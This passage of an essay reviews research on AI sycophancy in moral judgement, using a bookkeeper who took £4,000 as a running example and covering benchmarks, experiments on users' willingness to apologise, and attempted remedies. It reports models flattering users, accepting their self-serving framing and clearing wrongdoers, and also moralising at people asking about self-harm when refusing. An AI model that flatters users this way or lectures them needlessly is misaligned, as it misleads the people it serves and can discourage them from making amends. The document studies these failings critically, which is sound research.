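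The one-word Reddit verdict has the same defect. "Not in the wrong" could mean that the act was fine, or that it was bad but the person had a good excuse. People on the forum can explain which they mean in the rest of the comment. The researchers removed the explanation from their test of both sides of a conflict so that they could count the verdicts.

Measuring endorsement comes closest to detecting an unsound justification. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that answers, "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but still flatters her, because it treats the wrongdoing she admitted as a choice that suited her.

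Framing is the best measure of whether an assistant accepts an unsound excuse. If the bookkeeper writes that she had no choice and the assistant bases its answer on that claim, it has accepted her excuse without examining it. But the label would also apply if the assistant accepted a claim about her boss's motives, which might have nothing to do with her blame.

Validation is the least informative measure of how models respond to pleas, because a reply can sympathize with a user's feelings without taking a position on what the user did. The fuller reply to the sleepless bookkeeper would probably count as validating, although it told her plainly that taking the money was wrong. A model could therefore get a bad validation score by giving answers that supporters of both the assessment view and the no-blame view would recommend.

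The measure of indirectness penalizes the no-verdict view even more. An assistant that asked the bookkeeper where her employer would start the story, and whether he might suspect anyone, would be withholding clear guidance on purpose. *ELEPHANT* counts that as protecting her face, though the questions would be uncomfortable for someone hoping to hear that she did nothing wrong. The benchmark in effect assumes that a good adviser gives fairly direct answers. That is part of what the three views disagree about, so the indirectness scores can't settle the disagreement.

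### Newer models

*ELEPHANT* tested models between March and September 2025, and the newest was OpenAI's GPT-5. Companies have since released several generations of models, so the scores are poor evidence of how often current assistants flatter users. They are more useful for showing what changed when OpenAI tried to reduce flattery, because the paper compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had designed to be less sycophantic.

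| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validating users at fault (points above people) | 76 | 45 |
| Avoiding direct guidance to them (points above people) | 87 | 25 |
| Accepting their framing (points above people) | 34 | 41 |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% |

GPT-5 was much more direct than GPT-4o and contradicted itself about half as often. But it accepted the framing of users at fault somewhat more often, and it had the highest score of all 11 models on the unsupported assumptions. A user comparing the two would probably have noticed that GPT-5 gushed less, but she would have been less likely to notice that it still accepted her framing.

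In 2026, Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6's agreement with users still depended on the role it was told to play. They did not use *ELEPHANT*'s measures, so their result can't show whether the overall rate had fallen.

### Attempts to make models less sycophantic

One likely cause is training on people's preferences. Developers collect pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, and train the model to produce more replies like it. *ELEPHANT* examined such pairs for 1,445 advice requests. The preferred replies validated the user 38% of the time and were indirect 58% of the time, compared with 33% and 54% for the rejected replies. In another collection, made to train models to be helpful and harmless, the differences were one percentage point for validation and six for indirectness.

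These differences are small, though training could amplify them. Neither collection showed a significant difference in framing, so this kind of preference doesn't explain why models accept what users assume. It may be easier to continue from someone's story than to question it. Companies also have a commercial reason not to fix the problem, because people in the later experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted and preferred the models that sided with them.

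The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to be less validating or less indirect. When the researchers tried this, models dropped all reassurance, even where it was appropriate. The researchers then added "when it is appropriate to do so", but models tended to apply the instruction to every request or to none. With that wording, GPT-4o's validation of users at fault rose from 76 to 92 points above the human rate, while its acceptance of their framing fell from 34 points above the human rate to 43 below it. An assistant that challenged everyone's story would badly serve a bookkeeper whose manager really had called the money a bonus.

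Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better. When users were at fault, GPT-4o had accepted their framing 34 points more often than people did, and this method cut the gap to 16 points. The researchers worry that people may not want two opposing answers on a sensitive subject. For example, someone who has just admitted to stealing might find it strange to be given a defence of theft.

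They also rewrote the users' messages in the third person. GPT-4o's validation of people at fault fell from 76 points to 32, but its acceptance of their framing rose to 41. It cleared both sides of a conflict in 35% of cases, slightly less often than before.

Other remedies change the model itself. One shifts its internal activity, as it answers, in a direction researchers have linked to truthfulness. This reduced a large Llama model's validation of users at fault from 51 points to 12, but hardly helped a small one. The large model still cleared both sides in 62% of conflicts, down from 67%, so making a model more truthful about facts seems to do little to make its moral judgements consistent.

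The researchers also trained the small Llama model on pairs of replies, one that affirmed the user and one that didn't. They marked the affirming reply as better if people had affirmed the user in that case, and the other reply if people had not. On posts the model hadn't seen, training against validation brought its score for users at fault from 58 points down to slightly below the human rate. Training against framing was largely ineffective, and the framing score on these posts rose from 35 to 41.

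So researchers have found it much easier to remove sympathy from a model's replies than to make the model examine a user's assumptions. The bookkeeper needs almost the opposite. Telling her "You must have been frightened" does little harm if the assistant goes on to discuss the £4,000. But if the assistant accepts without comment that she had no choice, she could repeat that claim to her employer.

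*ELEPHANT* suggests that models could ask for more context before they accept an assumption. If a user writes that he thinks he can do a job, the model could ask about his qualifications. An assistant could ask the bookkeeper whether she had tried to get an advance on her wages. A supporter of the no-verdict view would want this, but *ELEPHANT* also notes that asking for evidence every time would make conversations worse, and that nobody yet knows how a model should decide when to ask.

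### Legal protection and moral clearance

People who confess to an assistant may worry more about the legal consequences than about having done wrong. The bookkeeper might ask whether she could be charged, or whether she should see a lawyer before she speaks to her employer. An assistant can answer both questions fully without saying whether she was to blame. In many countries, suspects may consult a lawyer and refuse to answer questions whether or not they are guilty.

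The advice can still sound as if it excuses her. If she asks, "Am I in trouble?" and the assistant tells her that a first offender who repays the money may avoid prison, she could conclude that what she did was not very serious. The likely penalty may be light, but sentences also reflect things other than blame, such as an early guilty plea.

If the assistant helped her hide the theft by advising her on how to keep the false entry from being found, it would be taking part in the wrong and leaving her employer to suspect someone innocent. OpenAI's instruction to account for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions seems to rule this out, and all three views would too. All three would allow the assistant to advise her to wait a few days until she has seen a lawyer, as long as it doesn't let a short delay turn into a decision never to tell her employer.

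The published measures would not capture these differences well. They might count "Don't discuss it with him until you've had legal advice" as endorsing her silence, although the speaker could think she behaved badly and should confess next week. An assistant can be clearer by separating her legal rights from what she owes him. It could say, "You're entitled to see a lawyer before you talk to anyone, and I'd do that first to protect your rights. But the money is still his, so I'd ask the lawyer how to tell him and how to pay it back."

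## Which pleas and feelings change a model's judgement

Suppose the bookkeeper adds a sentence to her confession, either "My manager told me it was my bonus" or "I've been very lonely lately". A misunderstanding about the bonus could clear her of blame. Loneliness is a reason to speak to her kindly, but on its own it doesn't make her less to blame for taking the money. How often models side with users overall doesn't show whether they treat these two sentences differently. Some recent experiments provide better evidence, because they change one detail of a story and check whether the judgement changes.

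### A stranger's story and the user's own

Someone on Reddit wrote that during jury duty they had recognised the defendant as a man who "used to be a huge jerk" at college. The juror had lost weight since then, and the man didn't recognise them. So the juror kept quiet and pushed the others during deliberations, and the man is now serving eighteen years.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this post as their example in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. When they asked a model to evaluate the narrator's actions, it called them highly unethical, a severe breach of a juror's duty and potentially illegal. When they sent the same text as a user's message, the model said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When they also told the model that the user had been feeling sad lately, it called some satisfaction at the outcome understandable and no longer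 took the man in prison into account.

The researchers tested seven models on 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. To present a post as a stranger's, they asked for an evaluation in five different wordings and took the majority answer. To present it as the user's own, they sent the post with no instruction. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply implied that the poster had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of three human experts.

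When the models answered the poster directly instead of judging the poster as a stranger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgements, GPT-5 dropped 40.6% and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. The models rarely moved the other way. Llama and GPT-5 criticised the user in about 4% of the cases where they had cleared the stranger, and Claude never did.

A model could drop a judgement without saying that the user was right. The labelling rules counted even partial or conditional blame as finding fault, and silence about fault as not finding any. So "if you knew him, you should have told the judge" would still have counted as critical, and the models that dropped a judgement had stopped assigning even that much blame. But like *ELEPHANT*'s measure of indirectness, the rules would count against an assistant that gave no verdict and only asked questions.

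### Whether the request for a judgement explains the gap

The two versions differ in whose story it is and also in whether anyone asked for an evaluation. A request to evaluate someone's actions invites criticism, much as a request to review an essay does. In the stranger's version, the models found fault with between 58% (Qwen 2.5) and 94% (Claude) of posts, and a remark that the narrator could have handled one moment better was probably enough to count. Li and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat the stranger's version as the model's independent judgement and any softening from there as sycophancy.

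Claude still criticised 68% of the posters when it answered them directly, slightly more than GPT-4o criticised when it judged them as strangers. It's hard to say which of Claude's two rates reflects its real opinion, or whether it has one.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also suggests that asking for a verdict has a large effect. It compared prompts on a sample of 1,200 stories. When asked for a verdict, four models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When given only the story, they did so in 9.2%, and many replies gave practical advice with no judgement. But the prompt that asked for a verdict usually also presented the story as someone's dilemma to assess, so this comparison has the same flaw as Li's.

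Two other experiments kept the question the same. When Cheng and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on both sides of a conflict, models cleared both people in nearly half the cases. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) split 100 Reddit conflicts into pieces, which seven small and medium-sized open models either read in order or heard while chatting with a simulated poster. In the chats, the models assigned a lower probability to the poster being in the wrong, especially early on, although the larger models mostly corrected this as more evidence arrived.

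So some of the softening seems to come from addressing the person rather than from the missing request. Researchers could easily find out how much by sending the juror's post as the user's own and adding "Please evaluate what I did". If the criticism returned, users could get a franker answer by asking for one.

### Moods

The evidence on mood is stronger because Li and colleagues compared replies to the same user, adding only a background note to one version about how that user had been feeling. The notes mentioned sadness, loneliness, distress, anger, joy, contentment or optimism.

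Loneliness had the largest average effect, adding 12.9 percentage points to the share of critical judgements that models dropped. Distress added 10.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 points, depending on the mood. Claude and Llama changed least, but Claude was more sensitive when users described their own mood earlier in the conversation, with distress then adding 16 points.

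Distress can mitigate wrongdoing if it made the act harder to avoid at the time, but the notes said only how the user had been feeling lately and didn't connect the feeling to what they did. The stronger evidence against the models' judgement is that joy added 7.8 points, about three-fifths of the effect of loneliness, even though being cheerful doesn't make a juror who rigs a verdict any less to blame. At most, the remaining five points or so of the loneliness effect might reflect the idea that unhappy people deserve more allowance.

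A better defence is that a distressed person may need comfort before criticism. That is often true, and a friend might wait until the next day to mention the juror's duty, but an assistant may not get another chance to mention it.

Li and colleagues found similar avoidance with 400 posts that stated unpopular opinions. When users were unhappy, models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing, and more often stopped taking a position. When the user had been angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that became replies with no position rose by 63 percentage points. In some replies, the model instead focused on the user's feelings, calling them "real and valid", or discussed the least controversial thing the user had said.

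Emotional content unrelated to the user can also change a model's judgement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* placed short passages about pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. The researchers left out serious events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. In one test, the unpleasant passages made a small Gemma model 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong. In another, they made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the decent option in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

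These numbers come from models with three or four billion parameters. The judgements of GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, shifted less. On longer Reddit stories, the passages still shifted verdicts by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help and made some of them worse.

An unpleasant smell made models harsher, whereas a user's unhappiness made them gentler. This may be because the passages about the smell addressed the model as "you", as if it had smelled the rubbish itself, and then asked it about somebody else. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that steering models towards anger tended to raise the blame and punishment they recommended when they reasoned before answering, though the results without reasoning were mixed.

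### Confessing and defending oneself

A model's verdict can also change when users show what they think of their own conduct, even if the facts stay the same. The fragility study took 2,939 Reddit posts and used another model to insert or replace a sentence. Some of the new sentences were self-critical ("I feel like I messed up here"), some reported friends' opinions, and some insisted that the narrator had done nothing wrong.

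The self-critical edits moved verdicts towards blame. Reporting other people's disapproval, as in "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", had the largest effect, increasing the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 points. Adding a line of self-defence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man tried to nudge his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious. He ended by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

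The researchers suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defence as a reason for suspicion. That is plausible, but the edit also removed the man's self-doubt, and in another post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". The models may have been reacting to the loss of remorse as much as to the self-defence. The average effects are also small. These edits changed 10.8% of verdicts, while the models changed about 8% when they judged the same post again.

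Even a small shift towards blame is a problem if it affects people who are too hard on themselves. English courts treat genuine remorse as mitigation, but the models seem to have treated it as evidence of guilt. The bookkeeper who honestly mistook the money for a bonus would then get a worse verdict for feeling bad about something that wasn't her fault. But admitting a pattern, as in "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is relevant evidence, because it weakens any claim to have acted out of character.

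Across all the edits, including those that retold a story from another point of view, models changed 54% of their verdicts that nobody was at fault and 51% of their verdicts that everybody was. They changed 30% of verdicts against the narrator alone and only 9% of verdicts against the other person alone. Unsurprisingly, verdicts in close cases are less stable, and cases with a good or partial excuse are often close. If a manager's careless remark led the bookkeeper to take the money, "nobody was at fault" or "both were" might be the right answer, and whether a model reached either verdict could depend on how she phrased her message.

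*BayesBench* tested how models respond in conversation when simulated posters tell the same story neutrally, while conceding fault, or while defending themselves. The style made no clear difference to the models' final verdicts. But when posters conceded fault, models argued against deserved blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. One small Llama model answered an apology by assuring the poster that there was nothing to feel bad about, although the evidence suggested otherwise.

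Posters who defended themselves got more sympathy at the other person's expense. A model reviewing the conversations marked 72% of the supportive behaviour towards them as unwarranted by what they had revealed so far, compared with 56% for posters who conceded. Samanta and colleagues measured the verdicts from the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers, but a user like the bookkeeper would see only the reassurance. A test that recorded only verdicts could therefore pass a model that regularly tells guilty people they did nothing wrong.

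### Ignorance, reform and need

Models respond to some pleas that ought to count. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 models to answer as participants in a study about scarce medical treatment. In the main scenarios, a patient who needs a kidney after years of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet loses it to a patient with no such history.

In one set of scenarios, the patient had either stopped the habit after the diagnosis or carried on. Stopping made little difference to models' ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit itself, but it lowered their ratings of responsibility for the disease and for losing the transplant. People in an earlier study answered similarly. This seems sensible for the habit, because giving up smoking doesn't change why someone smoked. If models treated the bookkeeper similarly, repaying the £4,000 would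 reduce what she still has to answer for without making the theft less wrong.

The researchers also varied what the patient could have known. Models rated patients as much less responsible and much less at fault when they had no access to information about the risk. They rated a patient who knew the risk about the same as one who could easily have found out. That fits Sliwa's view that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who failed to take care. Models were about equally lenient towards patients who had received wrong advice from a person and those who had received it from an AI.

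Human ratings barely changed with the patient's knowledge, so on this point the models followed the philosophers' account of excuses more closely than people did. The models were also much less willing than people to act on their judgements. About two-thirds of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while most models chose at random and rated it unfair to decide by past behaviour. This looks like an extreme version of Lacey and Pickard's idea that one can hold people responsible without wanting them to suffer for it.

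*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studied something closer to justification. The study gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then changed the descriptions slightly. Some versions spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points.

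Preventing a greater harm can justify breaking a rule, so a model should consider whether the user was trying to prevent one. Vivid detail is harder to defend as a reason, since the vivid versions of the dilemmas had the same outcomes and added only things like "terrified screams". Most models responded more strongly to the consequences than to the suffering or the family tie, while a survey of 132 people found the reverse. But the models were choosing what to do in these dilemmas, so the results can't show how much they would blame someone who had already done it.

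### Blame where there is no wrong to excuse

Models can also be too harsh. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons, such as that the act was wrong, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026.

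The models responded more gently and with more concern to requests about suicide and self-harm than to requests about other subjects. But when they refused these requests, they still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong around 40% of the time. The paper points out that people with such thoughts may already be full of shame, and that British clinical guidance asks staff to be non-judgemental. Someone who wants to hurt herself hasn't wronged anybody by saying so, so she doesn't need an excuse, and an assistant that judges her morally has misunderstood the situation.

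The study is better evidence that models moralise when they refuse than that they condemn people who confide in them. Its users asked for something harmful, which isn't the same as telling an assistant that they feel suicidal. The label also covered calling an act "harmful", but a model that tells someone a method would harm her may only be warning her. The category may have contained as few as ten prompts.

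Models are lenient with a sad juror but lecture someone who asks about self-harm, possibly because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests firmly and, separately, to give replies that people like. A model might then respond more to the type of message than to what the person has done. If so, making models sterner in general would reduce their leniency toward the juror but make the lecturing worse.

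### Sorting the cues, and the experiment that is missing

| Cue | Kind of plea | Effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could not have known the risk, or received wrong advice | Excuse, if the belief was reasonable | Much less responsibility |
| Could easily have found out | Neither, in most cases | Little change |
| Breaking the rule prevents a greater harm | Justification, if the harm is great enough | More willing to break it |
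| A relative is the one in danger | Neither by itself, though it can strengthen a plea of duress | More willing to break the rule |
| Stopped the habit afterwards | Mitigation at most, and not of the original act | Less responsibility for the results |
| Feels remorse | Mitigation | More blame in verdicts, more reassurance in conversation |
| Insists on having done nothing wrong | Neither | Slightly more blame in verdicts, more sympathy in conversation |
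| Has been sad, lonely or distressed lately | Neither, unless it affected the act | Less criticism |
| Has been happy lately | Neither | Less criticism |
| A foul smell | Neither | Large shifts in small models |

The table has no row for a threat or for unpaid rent, the pleas the bookkeeper is most likely to make. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering them. Its scenarios vary whether people acted intentionally and freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to prevent it. In one, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under his command both know, and the platoon leader chooses that building anyway.

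The researchers asked separately how responsible each person was and how much blame each deserved, so a model could judge the soldier responsible but less to blame. The 32 models they tested did not fully agree with two psychology experts, but larger models tended to agree with them more. The researchers also altered some models' internal activity along directions linked to factors such as foresight, and the models' judgements tended to shift as psychological theory predicts. This is some evidence that models can represent the facts on which excuses depend.

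But Yu and colleagues treat all threats, orders and pressure of circumstances as reasons why someone didn't act freely. This groups duress with hardship, although a threat to a child can excuse a theft, while rent arrears usually only mitigate it. The researchers also kept only the questions on which both experts agreed, which removes many of the cases where people disagree about a plea. And the models judged characters in a story, whereas the other experiments suggest that models become more lenient towards the person they are talking to.

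No published experiment seems to vary duress, mistake and hardship in a user's own confession while keeping the act the same. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Every message could begin "I moved £4,000 of my employer's money into my account" and then mention a threat to the user's child, a remark about a bonus that she misunderstood, her unpaid rent or her resentment of her father. Each plea would also need a weak version, such as a threat that left her three days to call the police. Half the messages could add that she has been lonely lately.

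People would then rate each reply on whether it called the act wrong, how much it blamed the bookkeeper and whether it said she still has to return the money. A model that weighed the pleas correctly would excuse the threatened bookkeeper more than the one behind on her rent, and would tell both to contact the employer. If loneliness reduced the blame as much as the threat did, the model would be responding to how much pity the bookkeeper evokes.

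## What siding with users does to apology and repair

It is a mistake for a model to tell the bookkeeper that she isn't to blame because she has been lonely, and the mistake matters most if it changes what she does about the £4,000. Cruz and Mata found that people who imagined a scientific explanation for their own bad behaviour expected to feel less guilty, but they didn't ask whether those people would still apologise. In the same *Science* paper that measured how often models endorse users' actions, Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to make amends after an AI sided with them than after it disapproved.

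### Three experiments

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their analysis plans beforehand. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged all four posters in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either cleared them or agreed with the forum.

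In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

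| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | Up 62% (2.04 points) | Down 28% (1.45 points) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | Up 43% (1.53 points) | Down 21% (1.03 points) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | Up 25% (1.04 points) | Down 10% (0.49 points) |

The live chat is closest to the bookkeeper's situation and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people hold firmer opinions about a quarrel they have been through than about one they have just read about. Half a point is a modest change in willingness to repair, though it came from a single conversation.

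In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, and 50% of those who had read an approving reply still did so. Writing an apology is closer to making one than ticking a box is, but the letters were never sent, so participants had nothing to lose by apologising.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain why they reduced willingness to repair, and it fits the worry that an assistant can discuss the bookkeeper's stress at length without considering her employer. But the researchers didn't test whether mentioning the other person alone would have changed anyone's mind.

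### Warmth, warnings and trust

In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half were neutral. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This gives the no-blame view some support, because it suggests that an assistant can be friendly without making people less willing to apologise, as long as it doesn't also tell them they did nothing wrong.

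In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI had written every reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly, but approval affected their judgement of the dispute about equally in both groups. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers didn't randomly assign this belief, so something else about those participants might explain the difference.

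Explicit warnings don't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to the approving chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. For some of this last group, the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

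The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. No banner reliably changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but an assistant that tells the bookkeeper she had no choice can't count on a disclaimer to correct that impression. The researchers suggest that models could instead ask questions that help users reason through a situation, but they didn't test this. Their suggestion is close to the no-verdict view.

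Users also liked being told they were right. In the *Science* experiments, they rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also rated the approving AI 6% to 9% higher for moral integrity and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that received no reply. Approval may have made people less willing to apologise, disapproval may have made them more willing, or both. The paper's title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore claims more than the experiments could show. If the bookkeeper was already planning to confess, the results don't show whether an approving assistant would change her mind.

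More willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement, either. For the live chats, the researchers chose conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and avoided clear-cut wrongs such as theft. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot instructed to disapprove would have pushed them towards an apology they didn't owe. The approving version would better serve the bookkeeper who reasonably believed that the money was a bonus, at least on whether she was to blame.

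It is unclear how the results would apply to a real theft. Someone who knows she has stolen may be harder to persuade that she was right than someone who left a sibling out of a party. But she has more to lose by confessing, so she may be more eager to accept a reason not to.

Most of the outcomes were also intentions rather than behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices carried a reward. That experiment didn't compare advisers who took the user's side with advisers who didn't, so it doesn't contradict Cheng's results, but it does suggest that a shift on a rating scale may not lead to a shift in behaviour. All the participants in the *Science* experiments were in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect apologies in different circumstances.

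Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University's School of Life Sciences, raised further objections in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal link between how developers train models and how users behave. But people flatter each other too, and Meng doubts that highly rated online comments or experts' replies show how people respond to one another in real life. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's warning that less sycophantic models may seem less empathetic and be less appealing to use.

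The point about human standards applies to the counts of how often models endorse users, but not to the three experiments, which compared one reply with another. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often see AI as neutral. They report that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results.

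On empathy, they answer that a warm style didn't account for the effects. That is true, but people can find an assistant friendly without feeling understood. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try approving, neutral and challenging assistants without labels. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the approving one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So Meng may be right that an assistant loses some perceived empathy when it stops taking the user's side.

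### Neutral replies and the no-verdict view

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. This is a serious problem for the no-verdict view. If the bookkeeper takes a neutral reply to mean that the assistant is on her side, the assistant has in effect given her a false verdict.

The severity of the problem depends on what a neutral reply contains. The user can easily mistake a few balanced remarks about workplace stress for approval. She is much less likely to hear approval in "Who else had access to the account, and might he suspect them?", although the assistant hasn't said that she did wrong. The finding is therefore a stronger objection to an assistant that avoids the subject of fault than to one that asks awkward questions.

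Making an assistant neutral also takes work. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models tend to validate users even without instructions to take a side, so they used a second step to remove any affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. Participants could then tell the neutral assistant from the approving one. A developer who only told a model not to judge might still get "that makes complete sense" in many of its answers.

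The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the approving assistant or the neutral one. After one conversation, people who had used the approving assistant didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps approval does less harm than Cheng's comparison with outright disapproval suggests, or perhaps the neutral assistant did little good.

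The second possibility would be a problem for the no-verdict view, because the neutral assistant presented several perspectives and this didn't seem to help people take the other person's perspective. But people can become less willing to apologise even if they blame someone just as much as before, so we can't tell from this result how neutral replies affect repair.

Another of their experiments suggests a different way that approval could hinder a confession. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then imagine discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the approving assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough, and expected to have to work harder to make the other person understand. Both differences were small, and the imagined listener was a confidant rather than someone they had wronged.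 Still, if a chat leaves the bookkeeper feeling that she has dealt with the matter, she may put off the conversation that would get her employer his money back.

### Forgiving oneself and letting oneself off

Even if she repays everything, the bookkeeper still has to decide how to think of herself. *The relationship between self‐forgiveness and psychological wellbeing in prison inmates* summarises three responses to one's own wrongdoing that the psychologists Lydia Woodyatt and Michael Wenzel distinguish. People may punish themselves, forgive themselves genuinely, or settle for what the two call pseudo self-forgiveness. Forgiving oneself genuinely is hard and takes a long time. It starts when the person recognises that she is to blame, and it continues until she can accept herself, failures included, and see herself as worthy again.

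Pseudo self-forgiveness makes people feel better much sooner than genuine self-forgiveness does. The review *Psychological interventions to promote self-forgiveness* describes it as reinterpreting what one did, for example by rationalising it, so that it hurts less. Someone who does this regains a good opinion of herself without admitting that she did anything that needs forgiving.

An assistant therefore can't judge its reply by whether the bookkeeper feels relieved, because she could feel relieved either way. *Validation of the perceived personal responsibility and desire for reconciliation scales* describes two better signs, which psychologists have proposed as marks of genuine self-forgiveness: accepting personal responsibility and wanting to repair the damage, often by reconciling with the person harmed. The assistant could notice whether she says "I took it" and talks about paying her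 employer back.

The earlier reply to the sleepless bookkeeper that gives only causes would probably encourage pseudo self-forgiveness, because it lets her blame the theft on her exhaustion. The reply that tells her to be ashamed of herself would probably encourage self-punishment, which doesn't repay anyone either. The fuller reply at least makes genuine self-forgiveness possible, because it names what she did and gives her a way to put it right.

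If self-forgiveness is as slow as Woodyatt and Wenzel think, an assistant that says "you can forgive yourself" in its first answer is probably offering the false kind. It could instead say that she may be able to forgive herself in time, and that telling her employer would be a good start. None of this applies to the bookkeeper who made an honest and reasonable mistake, because forgiveness only makes sense when someone is to blame.

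Some of this is true by definition. If genuine self-forgiveness includes accepting responsibility and wanting to make amends, then people who have it must want to make amends. The practical question is whether being told plainly that she is at fault helps someone forgive herself in this way or only makes her punish herself. The finding that guilt-prone jail inmates reoffended less is consistent with the first possibility, but those inmates hadn't been talking to an assistant.

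### Whether the influence lasts

A reply that makes the bookkeeper feel justified matters more if the effect lasts. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements can last for at least two weeks. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and had them rate on a nine-point scale how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

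After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to change the participant's mind, arguing for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, a second chatbot discussed harmless subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 after it, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, the average among 26 people rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after chats about harmless subjects. It is safer to say that the effects lasted than to say, as Teng and colleagues do, that they grew over time, because the changes between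 the end of the conversation and the follow-up weren't statistically significant.

The ratings might have shifted even without the chatbot's arguments, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like him.

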